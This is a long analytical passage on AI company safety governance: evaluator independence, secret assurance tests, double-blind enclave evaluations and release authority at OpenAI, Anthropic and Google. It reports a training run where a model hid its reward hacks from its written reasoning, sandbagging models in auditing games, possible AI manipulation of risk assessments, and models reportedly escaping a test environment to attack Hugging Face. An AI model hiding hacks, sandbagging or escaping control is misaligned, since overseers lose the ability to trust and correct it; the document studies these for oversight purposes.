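Metcalf and colleagues found no settled view among ethics staff on whether an ethics owner should report to an inward-facing executive, such as the chief technical officer, or to one who deals more with the outside world, such as the chief executive, the top lawyer or the head of product. An evaluator who reported to the head of product would have excellent information but very little independence.

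In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 92 specialists from AI developers, universities and civil society how far they agreed with 50 statements about what leading AI developers should do. Fifty-one of the specialists responded (55.4%), and about half of those worked at AI developers. Three of the statements were about who should oversee risk inside the company.

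| Proposal | Responses | Agreed | Disagreed | Didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit team | 51 | 86.3% | 5.9% | 0% |
| Board risk committee | 37 | 81.1% | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Chief risk officer | 38 | 78.9% | 2.6% | 10.5% |

"Agreed" includes people who only somewhat agreed, and the remaining respondents neither agreed nor disagreed. Fewer people answered the last two questions because these were optional. In the survey's wording, the internal audit team would assess how well the company manages risk, be independent of senior management and report directly to the board. The risk committee would be a permanent group of directors, and the chief risk officer would be a senior executive.

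These high figures are not unusual for the survey, because respondents agreed with nearly all of its 50 statements. Average agreement was 85.2%, and only the figure for the internal audit proposal was higher. Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording of the statements contributed to this, and that people might have agreed less if the statements had specified how to carry out each practice. They also didn't ask respondents to explain their answers.

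Respondents from AI developers rated the list as a whole more favourably than academics did, but rated internal audit less favourably. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), they gave internal audit an average of 1.12, against 1.73 among academics. People who work inside these companies may see practical problems that outsiders don't. But the groups were small and the difference wasn't statistically significant, so it could easily be chance.

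The survey supports structural independence for people who check a company's risk management. It doesn't directly support an information barrier, because none of the 50 statements proposed separating evaluators from product staff or withholding information from either group. Internal auditors also do a different job from evaluators. An auditor might check whether the evaluators had enough time and whether anyone acted on their findings, and could do so whether or not the evaluators sat with the product engineers.

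### How far to trust these accounts

Interviews are good at revealing obstacles because someone who had to turn a warning about harm into a forecast of lost clicks can report it, and outsiders would have trouble finding out any other way. Researchers using somewhat different methods, several years apart, also heard about the same pressures from launches and performance measures.

That agreement is weaker evidence than the number of studies makes it seem. Rakova et al. and Ali et al. both recruited some interviewees through referrals, and people in a small field tend to know each other. The more than 120 studies reporting that responsible AI had low priority may not cover 120 different companies. Most of the research also took place in a few Western countries, and only 9 of the 161 studies in the review by Deng et al. included participants from Asia.

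Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 professionals to get 25 interviews. Many who declined cited non-disclosure agreements or legal advice, so the studies may miss what happens at the most secretive companies. Frustrated people may also be more willing to talk, which is a problem with public statements by departing staff too.

Most interviewees were ethics staff, who have an interest in saying that they need more money and authority, even when they are right. Product staff have their own blind spots. A director at a large technology company told Ali and colleagues that ethical problems rarely surfaced there because the company was well managed, and that he had never needed to consult its fairness team. But academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

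None of these accounts can show which structure makes products safer. An evaluator who feels ignored in a product team may still prevent a serious failure because an engineer remembered a passing remark, while one who feels free to speak in a separate department may spend a month testing a version that the company has already dropped. To compare the two arrangements, researchers would need to know how many dangerous faults each one caught and missed. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments.

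## Tests kept secret from the teams that train the model

Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models, has kept some of its safety tests secret from the engineers who train those models. This is probably the clearest information barrier that any AI company has documented, though it covers little beyond the test questions. Simple arithmetic can show how much this narrow kind of barrier improves a safety verdict, which interviews can't show for any barrier.

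### Practice tests and final exams

*Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024), a paper by Google researchers, divides safety tests by purpose. A development evaluation helps the team building a model to improve it, and the team may run it regularly on successive versions. An assurance evaluation informs the decision on whether to release the model. It covers critical safety categories and uses prompts "unavailable to the development team".

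According to Google's report on the first Gemini models, reposted by HackerNoon, the Gemini team designs its own development evaluations or borrows academic benchmarks. It uses them for "hill-climbing", which means changing the model in small steps and keeping whatever raises the score. A group outside the model development team runs the assurance evaluations, usually at the end of a training run or another milestone. The development team never gets the prompts and receives only high-level feedback.

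Specialists can write the secret tests as well as run them. Google's *Imagen 4 Model Card* says that specialised teams developed and conducted the assurance evaluations for Imagen 4, an image generator, independently of the development team. The evaluations covered content safety, including child safety, and representation.

Testers giving high-level feedback might tell engineers that a model gives reckless medical advice to people who say they are nurses, without quoting any test prompts. The engineers would then have to fix the general weakness.

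Before Google released the first Gemini models, its Responsibility and Safety Council, a panel of senior Google DeepMind experts, met to learn about the assurance evaluations so that members could interpret the results. Weidinger and colleagues present the meeting as education. It may also help because people who have already discussed what a bad score would mean will find it harder to explain one away.

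The council is not separated from the business. According to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*, the co-chairs are the company's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, and its vice president for responsibility, Helen King. A chief operating officer presumably also knows the launch plans, like the bank executives "above the wall".

Evaluators and engineers still talk to each other. Weidinger and colleagues report that most proposed evaluations need several rounds of discussion between the model team and subject experts before the method is final. Evaluators also learn from Google's products. Earlier releases had suggested that people would ask Gemini about medicine, employment and current affairs, so Google paid particular attention to those subjects. The barrier therefore leaves evaluators with most of the product knowledge they need.

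### How a practice score becomes too good

Weidinger and colleagues give two reasons for hiding the prompts. One is data contamination, which happens when test questions end up in a model's training data. Suppose a model breaks the safety rules on 10% of prompts, and a test has 400 prompts. If 200 leak into the training data and the model learns safe answers to only those 200, the measured violation rate will fall to 5%, while the rate users encounter will still be 10%.

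Contamination, the leaking of benchmark data into training data, is common. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of it in about half of 31 language models. It also cites Schaeffer and colleagues, who found that contamination inflates scores more in larger models.

The other reason is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming for it. This can happen even if nothing leaks and everyone is honest.

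Suppose again that a model's true violation rate is 10% and the test has 400 prompts. On average the model will fail 40 of them, but the number varies with which prompts are in the test and how the model answers. The standard error, a measure of how much a score typically differs from the true rate, is √(0.10 × 0.90 / 400) = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points. About 95% of the time, the score will be between 7% and 13%.

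Now suppose the engineers train 20 versions of the model, each with a true violation rate of 10%, and keep the one with the lowest score. If the errors are independent, the lowest of 20 scores will on average be about 1.87 standard errors, or 2.8 points, below the true rate, so the chosen version will appear to break the rules about 7.2% of the time. The engineers will think they have removed more than a quarter of the violations when they have removed none. If a separate team tests the chosen version on 400 new prompts, its score will on average be 10% again.

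This could change a release decision. If the company requires a score of 8% or lower, a single version with a true rate of 10% has about a one in ten chance of passing by luck. If the company tests 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is almost 90%.

Assuming independent errors usually overstates the illusion, because engineers normally test every version on the same prompts, and all the versions tend to fail on the hard ones. If the errors had a correlation of 0.75, the best of 20 would score about 8.6% on average, the same as with independent errors and four times as many prompts. But engineers who can read the failed prompts may train the model on similar ones, which can inflate the score much more than picking a lucky version does.

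Keeping the test secret isn't enough if the engineers can submit all 20 versions and see each score, because they would get the same misleading 7.2% without reading a single prompt. Trask and colleagues mention a similar case, which Singh and colleagues documented in 2025. A leading AI company privately tested 27 versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, and then published the top scorer. A company that wants a reliable secret test has to limit the number of attempts or keep writing new prompts. Running assurance evaluations only at milestones, as Google did for the first Gemini models, limits the attempts.

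### What Google has published since

Google still used both terms in April 2025, when a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the latest Gemini model had gone through "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" before its release and that a report with more safety information would follow.

By November, Google DeepMind no longer included assurance evaluations in its main list of tests. The list in its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) consists of development evaluations, human and automated red teaming, and ethics and safety reviews. Google describes the list as incomplete, so it may still run assurance evaluations. Some separation remains in the human red teaming, where specialists outside the model development team attack the model and pass high-level findings back. The card doesn't specify whether the engineers can see the specialists' prompts. Leaks also matter somewhat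 less with skilled human testers, because they can change their approach during a conversation.

The safety scores in the card come from automated development evaluations. These are the scores the public sees, and the ones repeated use is most likely to inflate. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* model card (2026) also has a section for development results. Outside testers have become more visible, though. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on independent external testing for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation.

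### When a warning sign enters training

A company may need to keep more than test prompts out of training. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety staff can read it for signs of cheating. For example, a model trained to fix software might write code that passes the tests without fixing the fault, a kind of shortcut researchers call reward hacking. The model's reasoning might mention this plan.

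*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's safety report. The run was small and not part of any production model.

During the run, the features of the model's solutions that Google associates with hacking increased by 26%, while words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. Someone who monitored only those words would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46.

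In a comparable run without "thought visibility", where the reasoning did not affect the penalty, the model mentioned hacking at about the same rate throughout. The penalty therefore probably caused the change. The mechanism resembles the selection of a lucky version, because training favours whatever scores well. A model can avoid a penalty on its reasoning either by taking fewer shortcuts or by not writing about them.

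One small run is not enough to predict how large the effect would be in a production model, but Google treats it as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. This policy in effect puts a barrier between a source of evidence and the training process, without needing to separate groups of staff.

### A test that neither side can read

Outside evaluators have more trouble keeping their prompts secret. To test a company's model, they usually have to send the company their prompts in readable form. The company can promise not to store them, but Trask and colleagues point out that prompts could still leak into later training by accident. The evaluators could instead ask for a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, but companies rarely agree because anyone with the weights could run the model or steal it.

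*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced a way to avoid this problem. Google let two outside organisations test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model that was no longer its latest, without either side having to hand over its secrets. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, used prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

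The tests ran inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory, so that even the computer's owner can't read it. Trask and colleagues set out the procedure in seven steps:

1. The company prepares the model's weights and the code that runs it. The evaluator prepares the prompts and the code that analyses the answers.
2. One side starts the enclave and pays for it. This side can switch the enclave off but gets no other special power.
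3. Each side asks the enclave for a signed fingerprint of the software it is running, and checks that this is the software they agreed on. Any change to the software would change the fingerprint.
4. If necessary, each side uploads a dummy version of its model or test, so that the other can write code that works with it.
5. Both sides upload the real material. They may black out parts of their code that contain trade secrets.
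6. Each side reviews the other's code. Software confirms that the blacked-out parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
7. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to whichever side they have agreed should receive it.

Google could see neither the prompts nor the model's answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. (OpenMined is the non-profit that makes the software for exchanging and approving code.) The evaluators could see the answers but not the weights. AVERI's prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed, and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Its staff decrypted and graded the answers.

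OpenMined's software had already worked in a 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. But that trial used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of public data, so neither side had any secrets at risk.

The 2026 pilot still required the evaluators to trust Google in some respects. Gemini depends on proprietary code, and rewriting it with open-source parts would have taken too much work, so the checks in step 6 couldn't cover everything. AVERI knowingly accepted this limit. Google's own services also signed and verified the fingerprint in step 3. An enclave's guarantee normally depends on the cloud provider and the chip maker not colluding against the user, but in this pilot the cloud provider belonged to the company whose model was being tested.

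These weaknesses matter most if Google intended to cheat. The pilot probably gave good protection against the more ordinary danger that stored prompts end up in a later training run. The technical report doesn't show whether this changed the result, because it doesn't give Gemini's scores or compare them with those from an ordinary test.

An AI company could use the same method for its own assurance evaluations, so that engineers wouldn't come across the prompts in logs. The encryption slows computation by less than 5%. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were the main burden, and a single company would need fewer agreements. It would still have to decide who sees the scores in step 7, since an enclave doesn't stop engineers from submitting 20 versions and picking the one that scored highest by chance.

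### Evaluators who know too little

The pilot also kept information from the evaluators. That did little harm, because they only wanted to know how often the model gave dangerous answers to a set of prompts. Other tests require more access. Trask and colleagues mention probing a model's activations, the internal signals it produces as it works, and steering them to see how its behaviour changes. Evaluation code might be able to do some of this inside an enclave without revealing the weights, but this was not part of the pilot.

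Evaluators with little access can easily miss rare faults. If a model passes all 400 prompts in a test, the evaluators can be 95% confident only that its true violation rate on prompts of that kind is below about 0.75%. A model that has a million similar conversations a day could still commit about 7,500 violations daily. To find a rarer fault, the evaluators need to know where to look, and the engineers who trained the model are often the best people to ask.

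Evaluators also need to know about training to interpret what they find. If they had examined Google's small training run without knowing about the misapplied penalty, they could have read the model's reasoning, found few mentions of hacking and reported that the model had improved. Someone who knew about the penalty would have examined the solutions instead.

Researchers use "auditing games" to study how well people can investigate a model without knowing what is wrong with it. They train a model to have a hidden behaviour and ask teams to find it. *AuditBench* (2026) describes a game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, in which three of four teams found a hidden tendency to reward hacking.

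The outcome can still depend on how much access evaluators have to the model. *AuditBench* reports that black-box access was not enough for participants in another game, by Taylor and colleagues, to identify models that were sandbagging, or deliberately performing below their ability. With black-box access, evaluators can send prompts and read answers but can't look inside the model. A sandbagging model's answers may look just like those of a weaker model. Secret prompts don't solve this, because a model can sandbag on questions it has never seen if it recognises that it is being tested.

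Researchers can't reuse one of these games with people who already know the answer, which is one reason *AuditBench* compares auditing tools across a collection of models with planted behaviours. The planted behaviours may also be easier or harder to find than faults that arise naturally. *AuditBench* warns that a model which readily confesses is a poor substitute for one that conceals its aims.

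*AViD Workshop 2026*, a summary of a workshop on AI assurance, reports that outside evaluators often have limited visibility into how developers build their models. Staff evaluators should be able to see more. Trask and colleagues observe that people with access to the weights of leading models tend to have close relationships with the developer, for example as employees. A company that cut its evaluators off from its engineers would lose much of the benefit of having them in-house.

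Hiding tests from engineers keeps them from tuning the model to those tests. Hiding a model's details from evaluators is a separate choice, which protects the company's property but makes some dangers harder to find. Neither measure addresses pressure from a manager who wants a more convenient verdict. The pilot did both because it involved separate organisations that each had something to protect. A company that evaluates its own model already owns the weights. It may want to limit the number of copies to prevent theft, but it can keep the prompts secret from engineers and still give evaluators the weights, the training records and regular meetings with the engineers.

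Those meetings could reveal what is in the test. If an evaluator asks about one particular toxin, the training team may guess that the test covers it, just as an analyst may guess from a banker's question that a takeover is planned. An evaluator can avoid this by looking up the answer in the training records.

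## Where AI companies place their safety teams and who can stop a release

A secret test can only affect a release if someone with the power to delay the model sees the result and acts on it. The largest AI developers have published much of their process for getting from a test result to a release decision. They disclose far less about the people involved, such as who can dismiss them and what they gain from a launch.

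### OpenAI's advisers and its chief executive

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the framework's two capability thresholds. A "High" model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" model could open new ones. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it needs them during development, even if it doesn't plan to release it.

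The Safety Advisory Group reviews those safeguards before the leadership decides. It can recommend deployment, or ask for further evaluation or stronger protections.

OpenAI describes the group's members as "leaders" from across the company in the framework and as "internal safety leaders" in the summary. A head of product could qualify under the first description but probably not under the second. Under both, the leadership that receives the group's advice also appoints its members.

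The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversees release decisions. In September 2024 OpenAI announced that the committee, together with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its agreement with Delaware's attorney general kept the committee at the non-profit that controls the company. The agreement also confirmed that the committee could require safety measures, up to halting a release.

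A committee outside OpenAI's management can veto a release. But its members don't run the tests, and they learn about the results largely from the managers they oversee. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, they have formal authority but may have little real authority. How much real authority they have depends on whether evaluators can reach them directly, which the published framework doesn't specify.

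In May 2026 OpenAI added its Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, so the newer document supplements the Preparedness Framework.

### Two approvals at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, gives the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, a formal part in release decisions. Company specialists assess the risks of its models and draft a Risk Report, which colleagues check for weak methods and missing evidence. The company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then review the report and the comments, and decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment can go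 ahead.

Afterwards they send their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, along with the report and the internal comments. Sending the comments is a useful safeguard because Anthropic's directors should be able to read the original objections, although normally only after the decision. The managers of Columbia's last flight heard only a short summary of their engineers' concerns. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months rather than with each model, but it must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those already covered.

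The officer seems to have more power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which gives advice. The officer's listed duties include approving relevant decisions about developing and deploying models. The policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive. If the policy requires both to agree, as its wording suggests, the officer has a veto.

The strength of that veto depends on the officer's job security. The policy describes the officer only as a designated member of staff. It sets no fixed term, no rule on pay and no procedure for removal, which a bank's rules on analysts would at least partly cover. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also its chief science officer. A co-founder is harder to remove than an ordinary employee but probably owns far more of the company, and Kaplan had also helped lead the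 research that produced the models.

The officer also reviews major contracts, such as partnerships to deploy Anthropic's models, to make sure they are consistent with the policy. The officer could not do this if a barrier kept all commercial information from safety staff, because the officer has to know what the company has promised a customer to object to it.

Staff who think Anthropic has broken the policy can report it anonymously, either to the officer or to an executive who doesn't report to the officer. A complaint about the officer must go to at least one director. The board gets a quarterly summary of all reports, including unfounded ones, and Anthropic promises to protect staff who make reports. Evaluators can therefore raise a concern without going through their manager, although the company investigates the complaints itself.

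### When competitors become part of the safety case

Anthropic's board and the Trust have to approve a Risk Report themselves only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the risk that Anthropic's models add to the risk other companies' models already create.

Suppose rival models already give useful help to 1,000 people planning attacks, and a new Anthropic model would raise the number to 1,010. The total danger is high, but the new model adds only 1% to it. A company could cite such a small increase to justify almost any release, and so could each of its rivals. It therefore makes sense to take the release decision away from the managers who would benefit from accepting this argument.

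The safeguard applies only if marginal risk plays a "major role" in the decision, and the policy doesn't specify who judges whether it does. The chief executive and the officer presumably judge this first, because they receive the report before the board does. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of an earlier version of the same policy, points out that Anthropic can use the reports to signal that it considers the industry's overall risk unacceptably high even when it decides to proceed.

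If Anthropic considers that overall risk high and relies partly on a marginal-risk argument, it must also compare its models' capabilities and safeguards with those of its competitors and set out the benefits of advancing its own models. The safety assessment then includes competitive information that a barrier might otherwise keep from evaluators. To limit that information's influence, the company could have evaluators record their view of the absolute risk before they see the comparison with competitors, much as OpenAI's testers could have recorded a verdict on GPT-4o before seeing its approval ratings. The policy requires the report to contain both analyses but doesn't require this order.

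Anthropic also gives the complete Risk Report to at least 200 employees, and a version with few redactions to all staff with ordinary clearance. This makes it harder for managers to misrepresent what the evaluators found. It also lets commercial staff read the findings, unless Anthropic restricts their access in a way it has not published.

Anthropic restricts information for security. In October 2024, it published plans that included several levels of clearance and separate permissions for each role, covering details such as training techniques. These restrictions are meant to prevent theft and sabotage, so they could leave a sales manager free to lobby an evaluator while stopping the evaluator from seeing how engineers trained the model. A company would need to check that its security rules don't accidentally keep evaluators from technical information they need.

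Some of the evaluation work may no longer depend on employees. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), covering August, includes a review by Claude of the company's assessment of the danger from misaligned models. Claude has no shares or career to protect, but it is Anthropic's own AI model and product. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that sufficiently capable AI systems might do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and might also be able to manipulate it. Separating sales staff from safety staff would not help prevent that manipulation.

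### Who can overrule Anthropic's managers

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees, with backgrounds in fields such as AI safety and national security. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the arrangement is designed to insulate them from any financial interest in the company. The Trust chooses its own new members. According to Anthropic, the newest is Ben Bernanke, who led the US Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis.

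The Trust's main power is over the board. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November for its planned public offering, states that the Trust can generally elect and remove directors who will make up a majority of the board. Kingston, a business ethics academic, had already noted an April 2026 announcement that Vas Narasimhan's appointment gave Trust-appointed directors a majority.

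A company controlled by the founders would receive a single special share carrying 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Employees other than the founders would receive shares that carry votes on limited matters and no claim on profits. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, sits on the board, and Daniela Amodei, the president, chairs it.

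In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the first version of the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He expects the founders to run the company indefinitely, and the Trust to take over only once enough of them have left. If the founders need employees' votes to overrule the Trust, safety and sales staff both have some influence over the outcome.

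Mowshowitz also describes the Trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body, which seems fair as far as a particular launch is concerned. Outside the marginal-risk cases, trustees who objected to a release could replace directors, who could then put pressure on the chief executive or appoint a new one. This could change how the company behaves over several years, but it would probably be too slow to stop a model due out the following week. The trustees might still influence a launch informally, because executives know that the trustees choose most of the board.

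### Google's launch forum and its councils

Google approves models separately from the products that use them. According to Google's *Progress Report* (February 2026), Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases. Products built on those models go through central reviews by risk specialists and several other launch forums.

This division suits risks that depend on how people use a model. A review of a new Gemini model can't determine whether an office assistant built on it will leak one client's tax records to another, because the assistant may not exist yet. Reviewers of the assistant can test its tools and filters, but they also need to know what the model's evaluators found. Otherwise, each group may assume the other has dealt with a problem.

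Google's report describes expert reviews before each launch but doesn't list the review forum's members or explain how they settle disagreements. It describes responsible AI work as "fully embedded" in product development and research. Google's safety work also draws on user feedback and records of how people use its products. In 2025, a specialist team completed more than 350 exercises in which it attacked Google's models to find harmful content.

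Several councils also take part. Google's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 named the Responsibility and Safety Council, an AGI Safety Council and a compliance council among the bodies that might approve the company's response when a model came close to a dangerous capability. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.)

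The similarly named AGI Futures Council advises its members, who are senior Google managers and directors of Google's parent company, Alphabet, on the long-term opportunities and risks of AGI. Google's report describes no role for it in approving individual models. Alphabet's directors could presumably intervene through their ordinary authority over management, but the report doesn't describe how an evaluator's warning would reach them.

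Google DeepMind's leadership changed in August 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported that Hassabis would become its chairman and Koray Kavukcuoglu would take over daily operations. Kavukcuoglu oversees Gemini's development and reports to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. If the Launch Review forum still works as it did in February, it belongs to a unit whose head is responsible for building the models the forum reviews. Google's next flagship model was months late when the leadership changed.

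### Microsoft, Meta and xAI

The other large American developers have published less detailed accounts. Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025 gives the final decision to the executives responsible for AI governance, or to people they delegate. The decision-makers receive the test results and a recommendation that must explain why the benefits outweigh the remaining risk.

Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from the same month, a leadership team decides on a release after research or product teams and other reviewers have examined the remaining risk. The leadership team can approve the release, ask for more tests or require further safeguards.

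xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 set out a plan to make named "risk owners" responsible for areas such as cyberattacks and loss of control. SpaceX bought xAI the following February, so the people above those risk owners have probably changed. All three frameworks also predate these companies' latest models. None of them describes an information barrier between evaluators and commercial teams, or a rule that protects evaluators' pay from commercial managers.

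### The three largest developers compared

The table covers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in more detail. "Not disclosed" means that the company documents and statements described here give no answer.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Subject leads report to the head of safety; safety teams come under the vice president of research and safety | Not disclosed for evaluators | Not disclosed for evaluators; a responsibility team was due to move to global affairs |
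| Appointment and removal | Leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms | Removal of the Responsible Scaling Officer not disclosed; the Trust chooses most directors | Not disclosed for the Launch Review forum |
| Pay and equity | No separate rule for safety staff disclosed | No separate rule for safety staff disclosed; trustees are insulated from financial interests | No separate rule for safety staff disclosed |
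| Release authority | Chief executive or designee; the board may reverse the decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and Trust approval in marginal-risk cases | Launch Review forum, as of February 2026 |
| Information barrier | None disclosed between commercial and safety teams | None disclosed between commercial and safety teams; staff receive Risk Reports | Secret test prompts for some models; none disclosed between commercial and safety teams |

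The companies differ most on who has authority over releases and least on pay. All three let managers make the first decision about a release, and Anthropic and OpenAI also describe what a body outside management can do about that decision. None of the three has published a rule like the banks' requirement that a committee without bankers review analysts' pay. They may have private rules that do the same thing, but outsiders can't assess or enforce them.

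### What is known about safety staff's shares

Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta pay many employees partly in publicly traded shares, so those employees can hardly ignore how company news affects their wealth. Nolan reported that Alphabet's shares fell by around 5% on the news of the leadership change at Google DeepMind, which came with the departure of its chief scientist, Jeff Dean. An employee with $1 million of Alphabet shares would have lost about $50,000. News that a major model was delayed for safety reasons might move the price less or more, but an evaluator could see the effect within hours.

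Dean is leaving to co-found a public benefit corporation, which must balance profit against a stated public purpose. He told the *New York Times* that working outside a public company lets his team make decisions that may not be in the company's purest financial interests. The same financial pressure would apply to safety evaluations, though he wasn't talking about them.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and planned to go public. In its November filing, it expected to offer 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, worth about $58 billion to $64 billion in total. US securities rules require listed companies to disclose what their directors and top executives own, but not what their evaluators own. Investors can therefore find out how much the chief executive would lose from a delayed launch, but they can't see the financial interests of the people who wrote the Risk Report.

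Anthropic's policy bars people who carry out a full external review of a Risk Report from having a financial interest in the company, and the same applies to anyone above them in their own organisation. Reviewers also can't be related to an Anthropic employee or live with one. The policy has no such rule for the specialists who draft the report or for the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic could not apply the rule to them in full, because their chain of command ends with a chief executive who helped found the company.

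Shares can also discourage former employees from speaking out. In May 2024 Vox reported that, under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing staff could lose their vested equity if they refused to promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI replied that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and it dropped the terms. Anthropic's policy now rules out any non-disparagement agreement that would stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. Even without such an agreement, someone who still owns the company's shares has a financial reason to stay quiet.

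### OpenAI's safety teams move closer to research

Three reorganisations in the summer of 2026 changed where safety staff worked, but the companies announced no change to who could stop a release. The reorganisations therefore show the difference between where safety staff work and whether they can stop a release better than the companies' frameworks do.

Before July, Johannes Heidecke headed OpenAI's safety systems group. He had held the post since 2024, and his work covered model alignment and evaluations for dangerous capabilities. According to Stan, Wired reported that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, had told staff in a memo that safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, newly promoted to vice president of research and safety. Heidecke was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. This was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety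 organisation under a research leader.

Chen's stated reason was that safety work should influence development and launch decisions earlier, which fits complaints from ethics staff that they had met product teams too late. Evaluators who work under the same executive as the researchers may also find it easier to get training records and time with engineers.

The drawback is that one executive now has to balance research progress against safety before a dispute reaches the top of the company. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, someone with two jobs favours the one that the company measures and rewards more strongly. Whether that happens here depends on how OpenAI judges Glaese's performance, which it hasn't disclosed. The change put safety staff under a research leader rather than a commercial team. Under the published framework, the Safety Advisory Group still advises OpenAI's leadership directly.

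### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

OpenAI announced its Preparedness team in October 2023. The team assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The first version of OpenAI's framework, published that December, gave the team and the Safety Advisory Group formal roles in overseeing safety, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. According to Constantin's summary of that report, the company described the change as streamlining before a public share offering.

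OpenAI denied this. A spokesperson said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, now described as head of safety. The publisher of Constantin's article added this response at the top, acknowledged that it should have asked OpenAI for comment beforehand, and left the original text unchanged. According to the article, nobody appeared to have lost a job.

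Even if OpenAI is right about the name, the division of work could matter. Constantin argued that no single team now had the whole picture. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment, reached the open internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An incident like that involves both skill at cyberattacks and a failure to keep control of a model. If different teams study these risks, each may leave the other half of the problem to someone else. Vaughan found that divisions between units at NASA hid dangers in a similar way.

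On the other hand, specialists may know their own fields better than a general team would, and Jain can bring their findings together. OpenAI's evaluations also seem to have still worked after the reported change, because about a week later the company announced that Astra might have Critical cyber capability. But cyber risk has its own leader, so this case doesn't test whether OpenAI would notice a danger that falls between two areas.

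### Google moves its responsibility team towards public policy

The technology news outlet DIGITIMES reported in *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) that Google planned to move a responsibility team of roughly 90 people out of DeepMind in early September and into the part of Google that deals with lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES described the move as part of a wider reorganisation.

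Some people inside Google worried that the team would become less independent and less able to identify risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also reports a fear that the team would lose access. The move puts the team further from the engineers who build Gemini and closer to the staff who represent Google to governments. It could therefore reduce both access and independence, even though moving staff away from the people they check is supposed to make them more independent.

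Reporting to a policy executive could protect the team in some ways, because that executive isn't responsible for finishing a model on time and may care more than a product manager about avoiding a public scandal. But the executive may not want an alarming internal report while Google is telling lawmakers that its models are safe. The team would face pressure to protect the company's reputation instead of pressure to meet a launch date, and it might also know less about the models.

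The effect of the move will depend on working arrangements that organisation charts leave out. If team members still attend model reviews, read training records and test models before release, they may lose little access. If they have to ask DeepMind for each of these, they may end up like the shuttle's safety staff, who had to rely on the engineering of the programme they were checking. The fears date from before the move, so they show only what staff expected.

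The three cases also show that a separate safety team is not necessarily independent. OpenAI brought its safety teams closer to research, which may give them better information but make them less independent. Google was moving its team further away, and staff feared that the team would lose both information and independence.

### Teams that companies dissolved earlier

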